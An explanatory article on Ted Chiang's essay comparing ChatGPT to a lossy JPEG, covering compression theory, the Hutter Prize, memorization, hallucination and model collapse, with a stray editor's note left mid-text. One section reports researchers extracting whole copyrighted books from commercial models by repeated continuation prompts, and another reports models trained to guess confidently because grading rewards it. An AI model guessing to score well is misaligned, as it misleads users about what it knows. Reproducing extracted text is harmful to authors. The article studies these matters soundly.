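# Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web

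## What Chiang argued

In February 2023, *The New Yorker* published *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. He compared ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, to an image file made smaller by discarding detail. He argued that the program holds a rough copy of the web's text, rewords what remains, invents missing details, and understands none of it. Chiang has continued to write about AI. Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, summarised Chiang's essay of that year in *The Atlantic* against the idea that chatbots are conscious.

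ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token from the text before it. Tokens are usually words or parts of words. A US commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (USCC, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able".

Training starts with a network that predicts badly and a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The network assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's parameters to make that token slightly more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as the numerical components that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the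 text and predicts again. Whatever the model retains of its training text is in its parameters, not in a folder of saved web pages, which makes a comparison with compression tempting.

### Copies that lose something

Compression stores data in less space. Lossless compression lets a computer restore the original exactly. For example, if a row of an image holds 500 white pixels, the file can record "500 white" instead of listing each one. Lossy compression saves more space by discarding some of the data, so the computer can restore only an approximation. NIST's *Lossy Compression*, an entry in the US standards agency's forensic lexicon, calls the process "not completely reversible". The Society of American Archivists lists JPEG, the common format for photographs, as lossy and GIF as lossless.

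A compression artifact is an error in the restored copy caused by discarded information. Artifacts are easy to see in a heavily compressed photograph, where edges smear and smooth areas break up into blocks. Chiang opened with an example in which they were hard to see. A Xerox copier reproducing the floor plan of a house labelled three rooms of different sizes with the same area, 14.13 square metres.

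Kriesel describes the fault first-hand in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. It came to light in July 2013. The software cut each page into small segments, grouped the ones that looked alike, and saved one segment from each group to use in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, the software replaced one number with another. In a cost table, a 65 became an 85, and the false 8 was perfectly formed because the machine had copied it from elsewhere on the page. One copier model made the same mistakes on every run, while another produced different wrong numbers each time.

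Kriesel did not blame the image format, JBIG2, which has both lossy and lossless modes. The lossless mode also reuses segments, but it stores a second image recording how each reused segment differs from the original, so the computer can correct the substitution. Xerox's software seems to have left out this second image. Without it, no one could tell from the file which characters were on the original sheet.

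A blurred digit would have done less harm than a crisp wrong one, because a reader who cannot make out a number knows to check the original. In Kriesel's account, people caught the errors because they had something to compare the numbers with. A room labelled about 22 square metres was next to a much larger room labelled 14, and one figure in the cost table was out of order in a column that should have risen from top to bottom. A single wrong number on an invoice would have given a reader no such clue.

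### From the copier to the chatbot

Chiang moved from copiers to language models with a thought experiment. Someone about to lose internet access wants to keep a copy of all the text on the web, but has a private server with only one per cent of the space needed. Lossless compression shrinks ordinary English text several-fold, not a hundredfold, so the copy has to be lossy. It can preserve much of what the web's pages convey but not their wording, so someone who queries the server gets the gist of an answer in new words. Chiang argued that a large language model is much like that server.

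Chiang explains hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that models produce, as compression artifacts like the readable but incorrect numbers that a Xerox photocopier printed. Suppose that a minor composer's birth year appeared on one obscure page and was lost in compression. A model asked for it would still give a year, in a well-formed sentence, that looks as trustworthy as the correct one. A reader could find the error only by checking the source or already knowing the answer. Chiang argues that we should expect such inventions if most of the original is gone.

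Chiang also offered a mechanism, interpolation, which means estimating a missing value from the known values around it. According to FOLDOC's *lossy* (1995), a computing dictionary entry, lossy methods can drop data partly because software can often estimate the lost part reasonably well from what remains. If a pixel is missing between one of brightness 100 and one of brightness 120, the obvious guess is 110, which is usually close. But if the missing pixel belonged to a thin black line, the guess erases the line and leaves smooth grey where it ran.

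Chiang's example for text was a request to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. The web need not contain such a passage, but it does contain laundry complaints and the Declaration, and Chiang described the model as finding the text that lies between the two in "lexical space". The result can be funny and apt, but on this account the model is still estimating from neighbouring points, the same operation it uses to fill in the composer's birth year.

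### The calculator and the illusion

Chiang considered the best argument that a program might understand the text it compresses. His example was a file containing a huge number of worked sums. A general-purpose compressor would find some repetition and shrink the file somewhat, but working out the rules of arithmetic and writing a calculator program would shrink it much more. The compressed file would need to hold only the questions and the short program, which could regenerate every answer and also solve sums that were never in the file. In this case, the best compression involves understanding the subject. The Hutter Prize, a cash award for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, rests on the same idea.

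Chiang used GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descended, to consider whether a language model derives the principles of arithmetic when it compresses the web. GPT-3 could add small numbers but failed on most five-digit sums. A calculator does not get worse as the numbers get longer, provided it has room for the digits. Chiang concluded that GPT-3 had picked up surface patterns of arithmetic from examples without deriving its principles, even though the web is full of explanations of them.

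Chiang argued that ChatGPT seems to understand economics or history, despite failing at primary-school arithmetic, because paraphrase creates an illusion of understanding. Lossy compression, he wrote, "looks smarter than lossless compression". A program that restored its source text exactly would answer every question with a quotation, and few people would think it understood what it quoted. A lossy program has to reword the text because it has lost the original wording, and when a person puts an idea into new words, listeners take it as a sign that the person understands the idea.

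*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, also takes Chiang to argue that compression accounts for the apparent novelty of what models write, and that they have no underlying capacity to reason or understand. His argument combines a description of language models as lossy compressors with an inference that their apparent understanding is a by-product of the loss, and someone could accept the description but reject the inference.

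### Claims open to test

Much of the essay is interpretation, but four of its claims are definite enough to compare with what happened later.

- **Exact quotation.** A model holds an approximation of its training text and not the text itself, so someone looking for an exact passage will not get it back.
- **Invention and paraphrase.** Rewording and fabrication are both forms of blur. Chiang doubted that developers could remove the fabrication while keeping the rewording, though he left the question open.
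- **The training data of GPT-4.** OpenAI had not yet released this successor model. Chiang predicted that its makers would try to keep text written by language models out of its training data. The analogy gives the reason: saving a JPEG again and again from its own compressed copy makes the picture worse, and a model trained on another model's output would be a copy of a copy.
- **The condition for giving up the analogy.** If models began to produce output as good as their input, Chiang wrote, the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply.

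Chiang argued that a company that refuses to train on its own model's text is treating that text as worse than the human writing it came from. If training on the text produced a better model, that would be evidence to the contrary.

### What the copy is for

Chiang also argued against using a model to produce first drafts. His objection was more about where original work comes from than about errors. He expressed a related view of art in the 2025 interview described below, rejecting the idea that the process of making art can be separated from the result. The interviewer summarised another of his essays as arguing that people who use AI tools give up the chance to make the choices that art depends on.

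The 2023 essay ended by asking how useful a blurry copy of the web is to people who still have the original. Chiang argued that such a copy might be well worth having for someone about to lose the internet, but that nobody is in that position.

In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, published in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in January 2025, Crockett (2025) asked Chiang what the JPEG comparison meant. By then Chiang was putting more weight on reliability. A search engine gives the words of a page and a link to it. Chiang said a language model is like someone who has read the answer without really understanding it and is doing their best to rephrase it. Chiang also called models "genuinely amazing" in many respects, and said nobody would have predicted their ability to rephrase something in any style of prose.

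A model can predict a likely next word without having correct information about the world, and Chiang saw no good evidence that models would become reliable. He pointed to papers suggesting that more data and computing power were bringing diminishing returns. He thought the problem lay in the models' architecture, and that a reliable question answerer would need a different approach. He also didn't expect much from attaching a calculator or a search engine, since an unreliable program would still decide when and how to use them. Chiang told Crockett that language models give "a low-resolution version of the internet", which makes little sense as a source of information while search engines still lead to the full one.

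---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S5, the copy of the New Yorker essay. According to the researcher's note, a notice forbids using the page or looking for it at another address, and S5 is the same text at another address. I based the account of the essay on your brief and the other pages, and added my own illustrations (the composer, the pixel values). The account is shorter than requested and lacks the essay's own reasons against drafting and its GPT-3 accuracy figures. Its wording should be checked against a licensed copy before publication.

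## The case that compression shows understanding

Chiang granted that the best way to compress a file of solved arithmetic problems is to work out the rules of arithmetic. Some computer scientists have long said the same of text in general, that the more a program understands what a text is about, the less of the text it has to store. If they are right, a language model's ability to compress text is evidence against Chiang's conclusion that its understanding is an illusion.

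### A prize for small files

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has funded a prize based on that view since 2006. Contestants for the Hutter Prize compress enwik9, a fixed file containing the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood in March 2006. Anyone who beats the record by at least one per cent wins the same percentage of a nominal €500,000. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives Hutter's reason, which is that intelligence is "a slippery concept", while file sizes are hard numbers. A program has to find regularities in a file to shrink it, and Hutter argues that a program that finds more of them in a broad sample of human knowledge is probably smarter.

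The Hutter Prize's rules count the size of the program as well as the compressed data, because otherwise a contestant could hide the whole file inside the decompressor and submit an empty archive. The program must restore every byte without outside input, using at most 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, within about 50 hours on the test machine.

Hutter insists on exact restoration even though he thinks human brains are probably lossy. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, points out that any lossy compressor becomes lossless if it also stores a table of its errors. The lossless mode of the Xerox copiers' image format does much the same. A program that guesses better needs a smaller table, so it produces a smaller file.

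On the same page, Hutter illustrates the link between compression and understanding with a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML from which he removed twelve words. Someone who knew no English could guess a few of them by matching patterns, since "HTML" and "XML" appear earlier in front of the word "documents". Filling in "two" before a list of two items requires some idea of counting. A specialist in markup languages could supply technical terms that other readers could not. A compression program can leave out of the file any words it can fill in later. Hutter concludes that a program that restores missing words as well as a person does should get credit for the same understanding.

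Chiang cited the record at the time, about 115 megabytes, which Artemiy Margaritov had set in 2021. The latest award on the prize's page went to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in 2024 for compressing the file to 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of its original size. A newer submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on another, cmix-lex.

A smaller file can also reflect the programmers' cleverness. *fx2-cmix*, the developers' description of the 2024 entry, lists changes including a new order for the articles and a faster way of transforming Wikipedia's text before compression. The developers' reordering of the articles doesn't mean that the program understands Wikipedia better.

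Without the prize's hardware limits, programs can shrink the file further. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney) ranks programs on the same gigabyte, and lists about 323 megabytes for gzip, a common general-purpose compressor, and 107 for nncp, which uses a neural network. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compresses it to 105,388,353 bytes with a Transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The program needs two high-end Nvidia processors and about a week. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that a dozen compressors that combine neural networks with other methods can beat tufazip's result.

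### Why predicting is compressing

Arithmetic coding turns any next-symbol predictor into a lossless compressor by representing a whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. The coder divides that range among all the possible first words, giving each a share equal to the probability the model assigns it, and keeps the share of the actual first word. It then divides that share among the possible second words in the same way, and so on to the end of the text.

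Suppose a text has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as they come up. The order in which the coder lists the candidate words decides where each share lies. One possible run looks like this:

| Word | Probability | Range that remains | Width | Binary digits so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/8 to 1/4 | 1/8 | 001 |
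| Third | 1/8 | 15/64 to 16/64 | 1/64 | 001111 |

Every binary fraction that starts 0.001111 falls in the final range, so those six digits identify the text, which takes about 6 bits to encode. With a worse model that gave each word a probability of only 1/16, the final range would be 1/4,096 wide and the text would take about 12 bits. The coder sometimes needs an extra bit or so to specify a number inside the range, but only once for the whole text.

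To restore the text, the decoder runs the same model, uses the same probabilities to divide the range in the same way, and finds the word whose share contains the number. It then feeds that first word to the model to get the probabilities for the second. The two computers have to run exactly the same model, because even a slightly different probability would move the boundaries.

A word with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 for 1/4 and 3 for 1/8. Doubling the probability of the right word saves one bit. Log-loss, the training objective of language models, is the average number of bits per word, which is 2 for the better model above and 4 for the worse one. Training that lowers the log-loss on a text therefore shortens the compressed text by the same number of bits per word. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues say in *Language Modeling Is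 Compression* (2023) that current training methods "use a maximum-compression objective".

Conversely, a compressor can serve as a predictor if someone tries each possible continuation and checks which adds least to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to generate new data.

"Lossy" is therefore a partly misleading word for a language model. The parameters alone give an approximation of the training text, but together with a text's compressed code they restore that text exactly, including its spelling mistakes. This works even for a text the model never saw in training, though an unusual one needs a longer code. Someone chatting with ChatGPT uses the model without such a code. The program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, which amounts to feeding the decoder random digits, so it produces text that is probable under the model rather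 than a particular original. Chiang's word fits the chatbot fairly well, but the loss comes from the missing code as much as from the model.

### What language models can compress

In 2023 Delétang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and including Hutter, measured how well existing models compress. They cut the prize's gigabyte of Wikipedia into pieces of 2,048 bytes and encoded each piece using the predictions of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. This reduced the text to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. But the decoder also needs the model, which takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. With the model included, the total came to about 1,409% of the original size.

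The second figure is the one that matters to anyone who wants to save disk space. The model's size is relevant to the argument about understanding because a model that big could have stored the test text, and Wikipedia is common training material.

Recall is a less likely explanation for the same team's results on pictures and sound. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%, not counting the size of the model itself. PNG, a lossless image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, a lossless audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla had to pick up the pattern of each patch or recording from the part it had already read. It generalized, meaning it performed well on inputs that were not in its training data. A far smaller network that the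 team trained only on Wikipedia text compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its size but made the photographs more than twice as large.

A more direct check uses text written after a model's training ended. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after the models' release. The 14-billion-parameter version compressed the articles to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip. In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model, which compressed a sample of Wikipedia to 0.94 bits per byte and a document newer than the model to 0.72.

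Greene also used the same Qwen3 model to compress *Finnegans Wake*, a 1939 novel that James Joyce wrote largely in a language of his own. The result was 1.87 bits per byte, about three times the figure for the news. The novel is decades old and the articles were new, so the regularity of a text seems to have mattered more here than whether it could have been in the model's training data.

The model's size is still a problem. Greene calculated that even the smallest Qwen3 model, at 600 megabytes, would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of news before it beat the standard compressor zstd overall. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern gives the example of a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte, which would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. Gwern argues that counting model size has made the prize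 irrelevant to modern AI, and would rather have contestants predict future edits to Wikipedia, which no model can have stored.

*tufazip* uses a large trained network without sending it. The sender and the receiver start with identical networks. The sender codes the first passage using its network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that passage in exactly the same way before moving on to the next one, so their networks stay identical to the end of the file. The receiver thus rebuilds the trained network while decoding. That network has 163 million parameters, but the compressed file includes only a 4.33-megabyte starting version. The 105-megabyte total covers that version, the decoder and all the coded text.

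This procedure also addresses the worry that the network has stored the text. The network has to predict each passage before it trains on it, so remembering earlier passages helps only as far as it improves predictions of later ones. Anything already stored in the starting version counts towards the total compressed size. A network that predicts the next token can restore a billion bytes exactly from about a tenth of the space, without using an uncounted copy of the text.

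### Compression and test scores

Predicting unseen text well is not the same as being intelligent in the ordinary sense. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a connection between the two. They compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using the newest text they could get so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

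Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was close to a straight line. In each of the three subjects the correlation was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect line. The models came from many organisations and differed in size, design and training data, so the result is hard to attribute to a quirk of one model family.

A common cause could explain much of this correlation, though. A larger model with more and better training data will probably both compress better and score higher, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. The study also covers only base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. Huang and colleagues note that models lose their general skill at compression during it. ChatGPT has had this training, so the result applies to the model OpenAI started from and only indirectly to the product Chiang described.

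Newer work shows that models that predict text better can score worse on tests. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on long books, changing only the context window, which is how much preceding text a model can see at once. Prediction of ordinary text kept improving up to windows of about 8,192 tokens, but scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice tests peaked at about 2,048. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that when the useful information is already in the window, training can reduce prediction error without storing that information in the parameters, leaving the model with less knowledge to draw on when a question comes with no supporting text.

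The test questions were short, which may account for part of the gap, and the largest model had only 750 million parameters. The result shows that a lower log-loss doesn't guarantee a higher score, but it doesn't overturn the earlier correlation, which Huang and colleagues measured with the same short window for every model.

### Two replies to Chiang

Two computer scientists answered Chiang's essay in February 2023, within days of its publication. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, Kyunghyun Cho accepted the comparison. Cho thinks of the training text as a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible text. Compression replaces it with a similar distribution that takes less space to describe, and "lossy" means the two don't quite match.

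The compressed version can fail to match the original in two ways. It may give almost no probability to something that was common in the original, or a high probability to something that was rare or absent. Cho calls the second case hallucination, and says that it is also "at the heart of generalization". Showing an object that wasn't in the photograph would be a flaw in a JPEG, but a language model has to give probability to sentences that aren't on the web if it is to write new ones. This second kind of mismatch produced both Chiang's passage about the lost sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence and the composer's invented birth year.

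Chiang had also traced both to a single operation, so he and Cho mostly disagree about how valuable that operation is. Cho's reply doesn't explain why the mismatch in a language model so often produces something useful when the mismatch in a JPEG produces smears. He calls this the real question, and asks which ingredients of the training lead to the desirable kind of generalization, and how.

Lance Fortnow thought Chiang had the wrong kind of compression in mind. In *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, he compared a model to concentrated orange juice. The manufacturer takes out the water, and the customer later adds different water and gets juice again. For Fortnow the water is randomness. There are many ways to write a good encyclopedia article on a subject, and Wikipedia's is just the one somebody happened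 to write. An ideal model would describe the whole set of good articles and pick one at random, without having to recover Wikipedia's.

Fortnow tied this to the Kolmogorov structure function. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The structure function splits a description of the text into a program that describes a set of texts with something in common and a serial number that identifies the original within that set. If the set has 1,024 members, the serial number takes 10 bits. The aim is to make the program as short as possible while keeping the combined length of the two parts close to the text's Kolmogorov complexity. The program then captures all the regularities in the text, leaving only random detail to the serial number.

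The first thousand digits of π are all regularity, so a short program can print them without a serial number. A record of a thousand coin tosses is all accident. The program can specify little more than the number of tosses, and the serial number must identify the particular sequence. An encyclopedia article falls somewhere in between. In arithmetic coding, the model corresponds roughly to the program and the code to the serial number.

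This works well for wording, where one good sentence can stand in for another, but less well for facts. A composer has only one birth year, so if the model's set includes articles with other years, a random choice will often be wrong. Fortnow conceded that real systems fall short of the ideal and will sometimes make mistakes, because no algorithm can find the ideal program in general and a practical one also has to run fast enough. A reader commenting under the post defended Chiang on another ground, arguing that the "original picture" in the analogy was the knowledge and grammar in the training text, not its exact bytes, and that ChatGPT does try to reproduce that knowledge and grammar.

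### What a file size leaves open

As a human benchmark, Hutter's page cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. At the lower figure, the prize's file would compress to 75 megabytes. Qwen3's 0.60 bits per byte on recent news matches that lower figure. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and it leaves out the model's own size, but a modern model seems to predict ordinary prose about as well as people are thought to.

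That is an average over every word, however, and most words have little to do with the model's knowledge of its subject. At 0.6 bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters about the minor composer takes 1,800 bits. A model that gives the correct birth year a probability of 1/2 needs 1 bit to encode it, and a model that gives it 1/128 needs 7. The second model would be useless to a reader who wanted the year, but the extra 6 bits add only a third of one per cent to the compressed page.

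Chiang accepted that the best compression needs understanding, so the dispute is over whether GPT-3 had achieved that understanding. Programs that work in different ways can produce files of nearly the same size, so neither the equivalence of prediction and compression nor a correlation across 31 models settles the question. For example, if almost all the sums in Chiang's file had short numbers, a program that stored a table of short sums and guessed at the long ones would compress the file nearly as well as a program that did the arithmetic.

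## Evidence on copying: exact quotation, invented facts and training on model output

In Chiang's thought experiment, the private server has one per cent of the space needed to hold the web's text. Meta has published enough about its Llama 3 models to calculate the same ratio for them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens, which average 3.94 characters each on a sample of English. At that rate, the training text comes to about 59 terabytes. The smallest model's 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the text is about 3,700 times the size of the model. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the ratio is about 76 to one, close to Chiang's 100 to one.

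The best lossless compressors shrink Wikipedia about ninefold. At that rate, even the largest Llama 3 model is roughly eight times too small to hold all its training text exactly. Chiang was right that most of the wording must be lost, but we can't tell from the size ratio which parts survive.

### How much a parameter can store

A model's size on disk is a poor guide to how much text it retains. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 11 bits to encode without a model. Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits the same sequences took with the trained model's predictions, and counted the reduction as memorized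 information.

The saving grew with the amount of training data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space held nothing from the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with an earlier estimate based on made-up facts to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

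The models in the random-text experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to Llama 3 is a large extrapolation. If it holds, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, can store about 3.6 gigabytes, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text, and the largest can store one bit for every 11 tokens. A token of ordinary English takes two or three bits to encode even with a good model's predictions, so the largest model could store perhaps 4% of its training text word for word, and the smallest less than 0.1%.

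Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with every duplicate removed. They gave each model 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. Models trained on little data could do this for every passage, but models trained on enough data did so no more often for passages they had trained on than for passages they had never seen. The remaining exact matches were predictable text. This evidence suggests that a model trained on a very large collection doesn't store the average passage that appears in it only once.

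### Whole books

A few per cent of a very large collection can still include many complete works. In *AI as a Compression Problem*, the blogger dkg calculated that a model with 100 billion parameters takes up as much disk space as half a million losslessly compressed books the length of *Moby-Dick*. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the number falls to about 100,000 books.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, looked for such books in four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered these shares of the text:

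| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure doesn't show how much of the book it had stored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Chiang's claim that someone looking for an exact passage would not get it back is wrong for these books.

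Chiang's comparison describes the other results better. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books, mostly ones that earlier research had found to be heavily memorized by a Llama model, and most runs still recovered 10% or less of the book. Extraction failed on all four models for one of the thirteen, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. It also failed on all four for a control, a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

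GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* looks much more like Chiang's blurry copy. None of the text counted as a match, but the model used different words to write a scene with the same characters, the same pale figure coming out of the trees and much the same events. It could reproduce a chapter of one novel almost exactly and only paraphrase another.

Repetition probably accounts for much of the difference. Each time a passage comes up in training, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make that passage's words more likely. A passage that appears on hundreds of pages gets hundreds of adjustments, while a passage on one page may get only one, which later adjustments for other text can undo. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models reproduce a passage more often when the training data contains more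 copies of it, and that larger models reproduce more of their training data.

Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, as Meta did for Llama 3 by filtering out repeated web addresses, near-identical documents and repeated lines. But text from a famous novel still recurs in excerpts, quotations and different editions. Training tends to preserve such repeated text better, so the loss falls mostly on rare material such as the minor composer's birth year. JPEG compression differs in this respect, because a corner of a photograph doesn't stay sharper when the same corner appears in a thousand other photographs.

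Courts have disagreed about whether this makes a model a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court held in GEMA v OpenAI that song lyrics memorized in a model's parameters are reproductions under copyright law, although TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* notes that the longest output was only about 70 words. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Also in November 2025, the English High Court found in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the judge. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was about to take its case to the Court of Appeal. In July 2026, the Munich court also ruled against the music generator Suno and compared what the model does to a JPEG or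 an MP3, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

### Missing facts and invented ones

Uneven loss fits Chiang's explanation of hallucinations quite well, since a model is most likely to lack rare facts. In a 2023 interview with TIME, Chiang said he preferred the word "confabulation", which describes a person unknowingly making something up to cover a gap in memory. He doubted that developers could remove it because he thought true and false answers don't come from fundamentally different processes.

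Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that partly agrees with Chiang's. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't retained. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict that data to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

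A model that lacks a fact could answer "I don't know" instead of inventing one, but often it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

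The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only when *p* is more than 3/4, so below that the model scores better by saying "I don't know".

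OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its small models on SimpleQA, its test of 4,326 short factual questions, without web search:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave no more correct answers than the older one, but it made about a third as many false statements. That is evidence against Chiang's doubt, at least in its strong form. The same process may produce true and false answers, but it also produces probabilities. When a model's probability is spread thinly over a hundred possible years, that is a sign that it lacks the right one. Developers can train the model to respond "I don't know" in such cases, much as a Xerox copy might show a blurred digit instead of a clear but wrong one.

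Still, 26% is a high error rate, and more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong. I think lossy compression explains why the model lacks a fact, and the incentive to guess explains much of why it makes one up.

### Giving the model a search engine

A model with web search can look up what it didn't retain, though Chiang objected in the January 2025 interview with Crockett that an unreliable program would still control the search.

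Two months later, OpenAI reported in *New tools for building agents* that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without it. The questions were chosen partly because earlier models tended to get them wrong, so 38% understates GPT-4o's accuracy on everyday questions. They were also chosen to have a single short answer that someone could verify online, which suits a search engine. Even so, the improvement is much larger than one would expect from Chiang's argument.

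A program can be bad at remembering an obscure date but good at copying it from an open page. In the argument, however, reliability is a single property that a program either has or lacks. Search replaces the hard task of remembering with easier ones, though the program can still fail to search when it should, choose a bad page, or misread a good one.

A chatbot with a search engine fails more often when the answer isn't a single date or name. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, covers about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously at fault in 31%, and 20% had major problems of accuracy, including invented details and out-of-date information.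 Current news is a hard case, and developers have since replaced the models behind all these figures. Chiang's objection was correct for the assistants of 2025 if "reliable" means that a reader can skip checking the source, although adding a search engine did make more than a little difference.

### Copies of copies

Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names public and licensed sources but does not disclose how the company assembled the data, so outsiders cannot fully check the prediction. Most of the data dates from September 2021 or earlier, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so it could have contained little chatbot text regardless of OpenAI's policy.

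In the later stages of training, OpenAI was already using GPT-4's text to improve GPT-4, though only after a step meant to catch mistakes. To reduce one kind of hallucination, OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list the invented claims in its answer, and rewrite the answer without them. OpenAI then used the pairs of original and rewritten answers to train the program that scored GPT-4's responses.

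Without such a step, Chiang's picture of a JPEG saved again and again is fairly accurate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small Meta model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this over several generations. Each generation did worse on real text. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

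Rare material disappears first in this process, which researchers call model collapse. If a fact appears on one page in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a thousand pages, there is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, later models trained only on those pages cannot learn it.

This degradation depends on discarding the original data. In the same experiment, the models degraded only slightly when a random tenth of the original articles stayed in every generation's training set. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the data, training each model on the original data plus the output of every earlier model. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when new output replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

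Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the errors add up, and after ten generations the expected error is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulates, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its noise moves the fit a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total expected error is then the first error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The web is closer to the second case, since old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear.

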